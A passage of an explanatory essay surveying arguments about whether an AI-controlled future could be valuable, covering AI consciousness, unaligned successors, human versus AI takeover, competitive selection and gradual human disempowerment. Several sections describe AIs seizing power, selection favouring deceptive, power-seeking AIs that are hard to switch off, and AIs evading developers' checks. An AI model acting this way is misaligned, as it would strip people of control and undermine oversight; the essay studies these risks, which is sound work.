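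Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, is less confident. In a reply to Barnett, he points out that animals have to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make this possible. AI developers can separate learning from acting. Training adjusts a network from outside, and the network never receives its reward as an input, so it may have no use for feelings. Shah gives something like this a 20 per cent chance of being right, and says the number is very made up.

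Nobody has a test that could settle whether an AI has feelings. A chatbot's claim to have them is poor evidence, because chatbots learned to talk from people who have feelings. Philosophers writing in 2025 still treated the moral status of AI as an open question with serious consequences. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them.

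An AI civilisation could have a higher expected value than a human one even if we were unsure whether it would be conscious. Suppose it had a 70 per cent chance of being conscious and would be worthless if it weren't. Its expected value would still be higher if a conscious AI civilisation were worth more than about 1.43 times as much as a human one ($1/0.7$). Barnett thinks this is possible, since AIs might fit more worthwhile experience into the same amount of energy or matter.

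A conscious AI could also create a future with hardly any worthwhile experience in it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew attention to this in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses. He distinguished whether an AI can suffer from whether it has preferences that we would be glad to see satisfied, and thought that its preferences mattered far more in the long run. A conscious AI might enjoy filling galaxies with unconscious machinery, but its enjoyment would be tiny compared with the worthwhile experience those galaxies could have contained.

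### How much would an unaligned future be worth?

Christiano's main question was which unaligned AIs would make good successors. An AI qualified only if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. One candidate, from a plan he called implausible, was a simulated civilisation that had evolved much as we did. We could test whether its members were kind to others in our position before giving them control.

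Christiano thinks people who say we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose, are picturing the children we raise. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture the companies we create, in which case the galaxy might go to an automated PepsiCo. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value we lost by failing at alignment, but added that more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

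Barnett is more optimistic about unaligned AIs, at least by the standards of total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing regardless of who has it. He thinks they would probably learn many human concepts from human data, and might be as conscious as we are when they satisfy their wants. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy AIs, whereas unaligned AIs might build the data centres. He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral by total utilitarian standards, though clearly valuable for people alive today.

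Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects nearly all the value to come from those who deliberately try to create it, because deliberate effort is so much more effective. He therefore thinks Barnett is wrong to stress the experiences that go with ordinary production and consumption. He also thinks that, as with the rival kinds of hedonium, one group's favourite experiences could easily be 100 times less valuable by another's standards, for the same amount of computing.

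Suppose there are 100 units of resources. A unit yields 1 point of value if people use it for everyday purposes, and 100 points if they use it to create the best experiences they can.

| Who controls the future | Everyday use | Deliberate use | Total by human standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who devote 10 units to good experiences | 90 × 1 | 10 × 100 | 1,090 |
| AIs that devote none | 100 × 1 | 0 | 100 |
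| AIs that devote 10, with a different idea of what is good | 90 × 1 | 10 × 1 | 100 |
| AIs that devote 10, with our idea of what is good | 90 × 1 | 10 × 100 | 1,090 |

The difference comes almost entirely from the 10 units. Greenblatt adds that the people who care about good experiences might be able to buy more computing cheaply from those who would rather own the best land on Earth, which would increase the difference.

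Barnett objects that an AI that makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons creates just as much happiness as one that makes somebody else equally happy. That is true, but Greenblatt thinks selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings than agents who wanted as many as possible.

Greenblatt's position holds only if thoughtful people would, after reflection, agree with one another much more than with AIs. He expects they would, partly because he thinks current training will leave AIs with messy and specific values. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge on such a narrow set of values. If other people's favourite experiences are also worth a hundredth of mine, then by my standards human control may be little better than AI control.

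Shah makes a similar case with a model. Suppose there are a million possible values, of which humanity has 1,000, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity would give Shah's values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI with $S$ values drawn at random would have an $S$ in 1,000,000 chance of including his, and would then give them a weight of $1/S$. Their expected weight is

$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

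a thousand times smaller.

Barnett asks whether Shah feels the same about the next generation of humans, since nobody knows their values either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 years ago. If it is so fragile that AIs would probably lack it, future humans may lose it too, and if it is robust, AIs may well have it. Shah reasonably answers that utilitarianism could be fairly robust among humans and still be rare among AIs. He thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, all of which future humans will almost certainly have and AIs may not. Barnett replies that AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain too, so their disagreement about the value of the future depends on what AI minds would be like.

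### A human dictator or an AI dictator?

Aligned AI might also obey one very bad person. In the Forethought research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group using AI. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty. Developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a child. Today's chatbots are more patient and honest than most people.

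Davidson realises that comparing an average AI with an average person isn't enough, because neither would necessarily be the one to seize power. Suppose we score values from bad to good on a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AIs are better on average, at 1, but we know less about them, so their standard deviation is 2. Only those who score below $-1$ would take over, which is 16 per cent of each group. The average score of those below a threshold $t$ is

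$$\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and $\Phi$ is again the share below it. The people who take over average about $-1.5$, and the AIs about $-2.1$. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse, although AIs in general are better.

Davidson then argues that this model is wrong, because willingness to seize power depends more on respect for rules and other people's freedom than on long-term goals. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control and still succeed in giving it kind goals. If willingness had nothing to do with the score, the AI that took over would average 1 and the person 0. His conclusion therefore depends on how separate an AI's willingness to seize power is from its goals. He also thinks that people who seize power are more likely than most to be callous or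 sadistic, and that an AI is less likely to want revenge. However, a dictator who had everything he wanted might have less reason to be cruel.

A serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that future AIs may train mostly on tasks such as software engineering, with automatic rewards for success. This could give them drives to finish on time and waste nothing, and AIs with those drives might fill the future with things of little value to anyone. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled concluding, after discussions years earlier, that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation.

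### Welcoming replacement and caring about humanity

Some people would welcome replacement. Alexander quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, as saying they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Hanson thinks human minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, and hopes that AIs will explore the rest and create far more spectacular ones. Barnett argues that we face replacement either way. We can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation, or we can develop AI, which might let us live much longer, and risk leaving the world to AIs.

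Barnett calls the wish to preserve humanity, over and above the people in it, "human species preservationism". He rejects it partly because it discriminates by species, and partly because someone who held it could accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He asks why anyone would care so much about an abstract category.

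People who care whether humanity continues needn't think that humans are superior or that an AI's pain counts for less. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without believing it is better than English, and would feel a loss if it died out, even if every speaker's grandchildren were happy. Many people feel this way about humanity, which they belong to and have helped to continue. This attachment doesn't justify every sacrifice, but neither do most things people value.

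Alexander would resist replacement even by successors who had everything on his list. If an alien fleet were coming to kill us and take the Earth, he would want us to fight, however conscious and artistic the aliens were. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to object when colonists tried to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors who didn't want to replace us by force.

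This fits Carlsmith's distinction between the fear that AIs will kill people and the fear that AI values will shape the future. Imagine a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this wasteful, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to behave more like this sect than like the alien fleet, joining society and campaigning for legal rights. If he is right, the objection about force mostly disappears. But people can tolerate a neighbour's garage full of paperclips because they still have their own homes. If the sect kept getting richer until it owned nearly everything, everyone else could lose most of what they valued without anyone breaking a law.

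## Could competition remove what people value even if no AI seizes control?

The paperclip sect could displace its neighbours just by growing faster. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how something similar could happen to a whole civilisation. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing more conscious and capable beings because it has done so in the past. Bostrom replies that this progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, all observers would live on the remaining planets and would see only success in their own past. Even if the progress was almost inevitable, it could stop once conditions changed.

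### Rented minds and endless work

One of Bostrom's two scenarios starts with uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain and run it as software. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for language and one for arithmetic, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more standardised. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and a third module to study her goals and make her decisions. Some uploads still enjoy thinking for themselves, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

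A collection of rented modules may not be conscious, just as we don't usually think a company is conscious over and above its staff. If the most productive arrangements were all like this, the economy could keep growing after the last conscious mind had gone, without anyone having decided to abolish consciousness. This is how Bostrom arrives at his uninhabited society. He sees no good reason to count on modules working best in bundles about the size of a human mind, though they might, because each module has to suit the others. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or swap them with other brains.

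In the other scenario, everyone stays conscious but has nothing to enjoy. Games, jokes and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but they may not help in future. The best-paid activity might be non-stop, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Workers who liked to stop for a chat would produce slightly less and gradually lose their places to workers who didn't.

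Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution will go this way by default or that it won't.

### Why hasn't it happened already?

Living things have always competed, so Bostrom has to explain why people still have so much that they enjoy. Part of his answer is that human preferences do not match what selection now favours. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Some groups have many more. For example, women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, have nine children on average. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct desire for children or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture might produce the same change sooner.

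Slow reproduction also protects us. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and a human child takes many years to grow up. An upload or an AI could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy could start work at once. Suppose an economy doubles every year, much faster than economies grow today, but its population of uploads doubles every month. After a year there is twice as much output and 4,096 times as many uploads, so average income is 1/2,048 of what it was. In practice, copying would slow down once uploads earned barely enough to keep running, because few could afford another copy.

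The economist Thomas Malthus feared something like this for the working class two centuries ago. Living standards have risen since then, but Bostrom thinks this shows only what happens when people reproduce slowly and don't want as many children as possible. If uploads could copy themselves without limit, a guaranteed income for each one would soon bankrupt whoever paid it. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because even at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only as a power of travel time, while the population grew exponentially.

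Hanson also thinks competitive pressure is unusually weak in our era. *Dreamtime Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, revisits an essay from almost 15 years earlier in which he called the present "the Dreamtime". He expects our distant descendants, like our distant ancestors, to live in a more fragmented world than ours, with slower growth and incomes closer to subsistence, and to behave in ways better suited to survival and reproduction. He thinks we can behave differently because our wealth has grown so quickly.

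### Would art and play survive as signals?

Being poor didn't stop our ancestors from dancing, joking and telling stories, so slack can't be the only reason people do these things. Biologists often explain apparently useless displays as costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health. Similarly, it's hard to give a witty speech without being clever. If future minds also needed to prove their qualities to possible allies, they might keep art, play or even consciousness for that purpose.

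Bostrom doubts that costly signals would preserve what people value, though he can't rule it out. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and software that copies itself doesn't need a mate. Future minds may also have ways to prove themselves that take fewer resources. Professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to Rolex watches. An uploaded mind could let an auditor inspect it and certify that it was clever or loyal, and the certificate could be as hard to fake as a violin recital while using far fewer resources. The signals that survived might also have no value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth. Future minds could send a similar signal by competing to waste electricity.

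The point about auditing seems the most damaging. People with excellent references still tell jokes at parties, but partly because they enjoy it, and the question is whether that enjoyment would survive competition.

### The price of spending 5 per cent on other things

A small handicap matters a great deal when growth is fast. Suppose two populations start at the same size, and each could double every month if it put everything into growth. The Strivers do this. The Players spend 5 per cent of their resources on music, games and caring for the sick, so they grow 95 per cent as fast. In ten years the Strivers double 120 times and the Players 114 times. The Players' size relative to the Strivers' is then

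$$2^{114-120}=\frac{1}{64},$$

or about 1.6 per cent of what it was at the start.

The Players have grown enormously. Bostrom distinguishes between dying out after losing your resources and surviving with an ever smaller share of the world. He thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the fastest growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported much better lives. Someone content with one pleasant planet might mind less.

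How far the Players fall behind depends on how many times the Strivers' economy doubles. If it doubled every 20 years instead of every month, the Players would take 2,400 years to fall as far behind, and would have much longer to do something about it.

Growth at the original speed couldn't last ten years, because a kilogram of anything that doubled 120 times would weigh more than half a million suns. Suppose resources run out after 20 months, when the Strivers have grown about a millionfold. The Players have doubled 19 times, so they are half the Strivers' size. If everyone keeps what they have from then on, the Players will permanently own a third of everything.

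This requires secure property. If resources kept passing to whoever could make the most of them, the Players' share would go on falling even after the total stopped growing. Bostrom doubts that property would be secure. Those growing fastest might rob everyone else in a coup, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Property rights also don't protect resources that nobody owns yet, and the Strivers would reach most of those first.

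The 5 per cent of resources that the Players devote to pastimes might make the other 95 per cent more productive, since rested workers make fewer mistakes and friends cooperate more easily. If productivity rises by a fraction $g$, the Players grow $0.95(1+g)$ times as fast as the Strivers.

| Gain in productivity from the pastimes | Players' growth rate relative to the Strivers' | Players' relative size after ten years |
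|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 97.9% | 17% |
| 5.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 104.5% | about 42 times the Strivers' |

Above about 5.3 per cent, the Strivers fall behind unless they take up music too. But competition would protect each pastime only to the extent that it helped a population grow. If one day off a week made people work better and a second didn't, a population that took one day would outgrow a population that took two. Caring for people who will never work again would be among the most vulnerable activities.

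People who value these things could pay to preserve them, but Bostrom thinks they would pay too little. A million people might all want the distant future to contain minds that love music. But each would realise that her own contribution would make almost no difference, so she would spend the money on something else.

### Moloch and natural selection

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) names this kind of trap after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. A page on the AI Alignment Forum explains Moloch as the forces that push competitors into choices that make sense for each of them but leave them all worse off. Suppose every bakery in a town closes on Sundays. One starts to open and takes customers from the rest, so the others open too. In the end each bakery has the customers it had before, and no baker has a day off. No bakery can fix this alone, because if it closed on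 Sundays again, it would lose that day's customers to the others.

Alexander thinks several things stop such traps from destroying everything people value. People have spare resources, their bodies can take only so much work, and firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can also agree on rules, such as a law on Sunday opening. He worries that technology will weaken these protections. For example, an employer can't make a person work all night every night, but can run a machine that long.

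Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. That may be true of the bakers, who might stick to an agreement out of loyalty to one another. But if selection acted on the unselfish 5 per cent itself, as it does on the Players' pastimes, that 5 per cent would survive only if it helped people compete, for instance by making cooperation easier.

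*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others, so it doesn't require genes. AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions, because companies want different kinds, build new ones from old ones, and imitate their rivals' successes. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be deceptive, keen to gain power and hard to switch off. He calls them selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever their motives.

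Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard the combine harvester was selfish too. Selection could favour AIs that are selfish in this sense without favouring treacherous ones. Customers also choose AIs that are useful to them, though Hendrycks points out that an AI might do just as well by only seeming useful.

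His three conditions show that selection will operate, but not that it will outweigh everything else. The Price equation, on which he draws, separates the two effects:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is how much of some trait an AI has, $w$ is the number of successors it leaves, $\Delta z$ is how much the trait changes, on average, from an AI to its successors, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection. The second includes any corrections developers make to each new version. Suppose 100 honest AIs leave 100 successors in total, and 100 deceptive ones leave 120. The deceptive share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. If developers find one in ten of the new deceptive AIs and retrain them to be honest, the deceptive share falls to about 49 per cent instead.

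Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this correction as well. A company whose AI has made no obvious mistakes for months will be tempted to save money by checking it less. He also argues that developers have put performance ahead of safety for decades. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play better, in ways that are harder to understand, and language models have picked up abilities that their developers didn't expect. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish AIs, because an AI can be hard to understand and still do what people want.

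An October 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, described in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, provides more direct evidence. They studied language models competing for audiences in areas such as advertising, election campaigns and social media, and reported that misaligned behaviour emerged. People's choices decide which message wins in these areas, so leaving the choice to customers may not be enough to keep AI systems honest.

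### When institutions stop needing people

People might also lose out through changes in their own institutions, even if they never competed directly with a faster-growing population. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of explicit pressure, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because of an implicit one, which is that these systems can't run without people. The implicit pressure is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

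A commuter can buy a coffee on her way to work because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. So most of what the economy produces is for people, and most people can pay for it because they work. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, much of this money would stop going to workers.

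Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, including in the jobs they would move into. The change could also look harmless at first. In a simple model they give, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Human skills might start to disappear even earlier. A student who expects AI to do all translation by the time she graduates has less reason to learn Japanese, and companies have less reason to train her.

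Companies could keep trading without human customers. Mining companies could sell metal to robot makers, which sell robots to data centres, which sell computing to the mining companies. People might still live well on investments or state payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. Some pleasures, such as virtual worlds full of AI companions, might still be cheap even if people could hardly afford food.

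States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have needed human police, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours. Automated police wouldn't refuse, and a government with enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

States that live on oil income instead of taxes give some idea of what could happen. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens (the small units of text that language models process), gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. These two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was already a stable democracy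 when the oil was found, and it has remained one. Norway's history fits the paper's main recommendation, to pass new taxes before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

Culture has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive the ruin of every human who believed it. A small, mostly harmless example of a pattern that spreads easily through machines is Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, later models trained on what they wrote, and some models from other companies will now play the character after a few lines of prompting.

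Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss leads to another

The three systems may keep one another in check, since states regulate companies and public opinion influences states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that replace workers with AI would have similar reasons to lobby against limits on AI, and more money to do so as they grew.

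Solving the problem in one place may also make it worse in another. If AI put most people out of work, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government to keep paying them, when it no longer needed their taxes and so had less reason to care what they thought.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a 2014 book chapter. That is weak support for such a strong claim, and where the spiral starts may not matter much if each system affects the other two.

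Human influence could also weaken while people still had jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs alone. Suppose a newspaper's reporters let an assistant choose their topics and draft their opinions. If the paper produces more stories at lower cost, it may drive out rivals whose reporters still think for themselves. The news would then reflect human judgement less and less, even though every story had a human name on it. This is a plausible early stage of the process, although evidence that people defer to assistants wouldn't show that such teams outcompete others, or that their work departs from what people value.

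### Could people keep their influence?

Pensioners are a reason to doubt that people have influence only when others need their work. Most have stopped working, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among working people who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and humans still count the votes and enforce the law. If nobody's work were needed, people would have to rely on votes alone for the protection they now also get from earning wages and being able to strike or disobey.

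People might rely on owning the companies that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats still stayed comfortable for generations, which suggests that ownership may protect people's living standards for longer than it protects their influence.

Giving everyone a loyal AI would help, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But institutions could gradually stop serving those interests even if every AI did exactly what it was told. An AI that runs a firm for its shareholders may obediently replace all the staff, and one that works for a government may automate the police. The people giving the instructions would be responding to competition, as the bakers were.

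*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from losing power permanently. For example, someone who leaves her finances to an accountant can still sack him. On this view, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

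Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking metrics such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could reverse it. It would also help to measure how long a hospital or a tax office could manage without its AI systems, and what it would cost to replace them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios in which people slowly lose their place assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress depends on investment, working supply chains and public order, and mass unemployment could disrupt all of them. A crisis might therefore halt the process and give people a chance to change course. It might equally just delay the process, if companies and states faced the same incentives afterwards.

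Competition between states may be the hardest part to change. If one country limits AI to protect its citizens, it may fall behind countries that don't. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes two talks on this problem from July 2025. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens, as has sometimes happened before. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common. In his model, states that look after their citizens can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Duvenaud, one of the organisers and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests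 to be respected once AI can do everything people can.

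## Can humane values hold their own in competition?

One answer to Duvenaud is that people with good values can keep up by copying whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser competing for galaxies. Both need energy, factories and defences. If the paperclip maximiser finds a faster way to build factories, the utilitarian can use it too. They behave identically until the end, when they turn the resources they have won into happy beings and paperclips respectively.

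According to Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), humane values can hold their own only if a similarly sized group of people can do something equivalent to whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the distant future, and gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If there were such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the strategy herself, as if she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

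Applied to the future, the argument implies that people can expect to keep the share of resources they start with. Suppose people control 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. People could divide their resources among 99 groups, each with as much as the AI and using the same strategy. All 100 competitors would be in the same position, so each could expect 1 per cent of the future, and people could expect 99 per cent in total. They could do even better by joining forces to shut the AI down. By the same reasoning, people who started with 1 per cent could expect to keep only 1 per cent.

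People can copy an AI's strategy only if they have equally capable AIs that will work for them. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, doubts that obedient AIs would be enough, because people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle long-term plan. An AI that defers to its owner may therefore do worse than one that plans for itself. Christiano replies that the owner wouldn't need to choose the tactics. She could ask her AI to gain influence she can use later, and to make sure she stays in control of it. He is particularly worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

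### Races that nobody wants

Competitors can make each other worse off even when they are evenly matched, as the bakers did by opening on Sundays. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would have the same problem if each burned most of the matter it found to reach the next galaxy first, because less would be left for happy beings or paperclips.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about races like these, because everyone involved wants them to stop. The competitors need a way to make promises others can rely on, and better technology may provide one. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish clearly enough between these races and a harder problem, in which good values are themselves a disadvantage.

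### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith's main example of the harder problem is a "locust", an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser could copy this strategy without destroying the resources it was competing for. They couldn't negotiate an end to the race either, because the locust wants the race itself.

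A 1 per cent advantage in speed could decide a competition between two civilisations spreading through space. If they start from the same place, and each galaxy belongs to whoever gets there first, the faster civilisation gets everything beyond the point where it overtakes the other. A ten-year head start would keep the slower one ahead for only about a thousand years, so it would be overtaken long before it reached the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The speed of light might limit this advantage, because no rival could go 1 per cent faster than a civilisation already travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed.

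The damage also depends on how easily settlers could defend a galaxy. Defence might be easy, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. One reader of Carlsmith's argument puts the chance that it is easy at about 80 per cent, and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. But the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets, and easy defence would not help anyone who reached a galaxy after others had settled it.

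Good agents may also have more ordinary handicaps. They may refuse to lie, steal or exploit anyone, while their rivals do so when it helps them. They may have frail humans to protect as well. A paperclip maximiser could keep copies of itself in a hundred places, but people need food, clean air and protection from engineered diseases.

Just keeping the values you have can take a lot of work. An AI that cares what its successors will want has to test each one before giving it any power. A rival that would accept any successor can skip the tests and release new versions sooner.

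Some values may be easier to spread than others. Suppose a humane group and a ruthless group start out the same size. Each year the ruthless group wins over 2 per cent of the humane group's members, and the humane group wins over 1 per cent of the ruthless group's. The humane group will shrink to a third of the total population and stay there.

People who stop to think may also lose to people who don't. An agent may win with a strategy that causes a great deal of suffering because it never considers that suffering, even though it would be horrified if it did. Liberal democracies have competed well so far, but Carlsmith warns that a century of history has tested very few of the possible political systems.

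Good values would not necessarily lose to the rivals they actually meet. Carlsmith admits that he can pick whichever imaginary rival would do best against them. A real rival might have its own taboos or frail creatures to look after. Competitors also can't be put in a single ranking from weakest to strongest, since a shark would beat a gorilla in the water but lose to it on land.

Still, competition could gradually turn ordinary agents into something like locusts, even if nobody creates one on purpose, because anyone who starts to value growth or power for its own sake is likely to gather more of it.

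### Did competition make people kind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in December 2025 that competition has a much better record than this suggests. Plankton compete intensely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that every organism has limited energy, so a species that spends more on growth has less for defence. Another is frequency-dependent selection, which here means that a strategy works less well as it becomes more common. If one species spreads everywhere, other species gain more by evolving ways to eat or resist it. Similarly, a very successful AI would give all the other AIs a reason to look for its weaknesses.

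Millidge thinks competition also produced much of what we value in people. A group whose members help one another can beat isolated individuals, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger deters cheating, and play and curiosity help animals find better ways to live. Many mammals have similar drives. Human societies built on them to develop ideals such as charity, honour and justice, which each generation taught to the next. Alexander counts spare resources among the things that protect what we value, but Millidge thinks a lack of competitive pressure mostly lets values drift at random.

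Diversity among AIs would make a universe of identical paperclips less likely, but it wouldn't ensure that any AI cared about people. Humans also tend to be less kind to those who have no power. Many people who are very good to their neighbours buy meat from factory farms, and chickens can't offer us a deal or punish us for breaking one. Millidge accepts that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that AIs might cooperate with one another and leave us out.

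### When does cooperation pay?

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows when selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Suppose two AIs trade, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When they trade only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

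Now suppose that after each round there is a probability $p$ of another round. Each AI's partner cooperates until somebody cheats it, and then cheats for ever. An AI that always cooperates can expect a total of

$$3+3p+3p^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-p}.$$

An AI that always cheats gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

$$5+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Cooperating has a higher expected score than cheating if $p$ is above one half. For example, when $p$ is 0.9, an AI can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from cheating.

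Cheating becomes more attractive if the victim may not notice it. If the victim notices each act of cheating with probability $q$, always cooperating beats always cheating only when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

A victim that notices one in four acts of cheating therefore needs the chance of another round to be above 80 per cent to deter a player that cheats every time.

An imbalance of power has a similar effect. Even if the victim notices everything, one AI may be so strong that it does fairly well when its partner refuses to cooperate.

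| Points per round for the stronger AI after cooperation ends | When cooperation pays for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chance of another round above 50% |
| 2 | Chance of another round above 67% |
| 2.5 | Chance of another round above 80% |
| 3 or more | Never |

In the last row, the stronger AI does at least as well without its partner's cooperation as with it. If people end up with as little to offer AIs as that partner does, the prospect of future dealings won't protect them.

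### Which AIs would cooperate?

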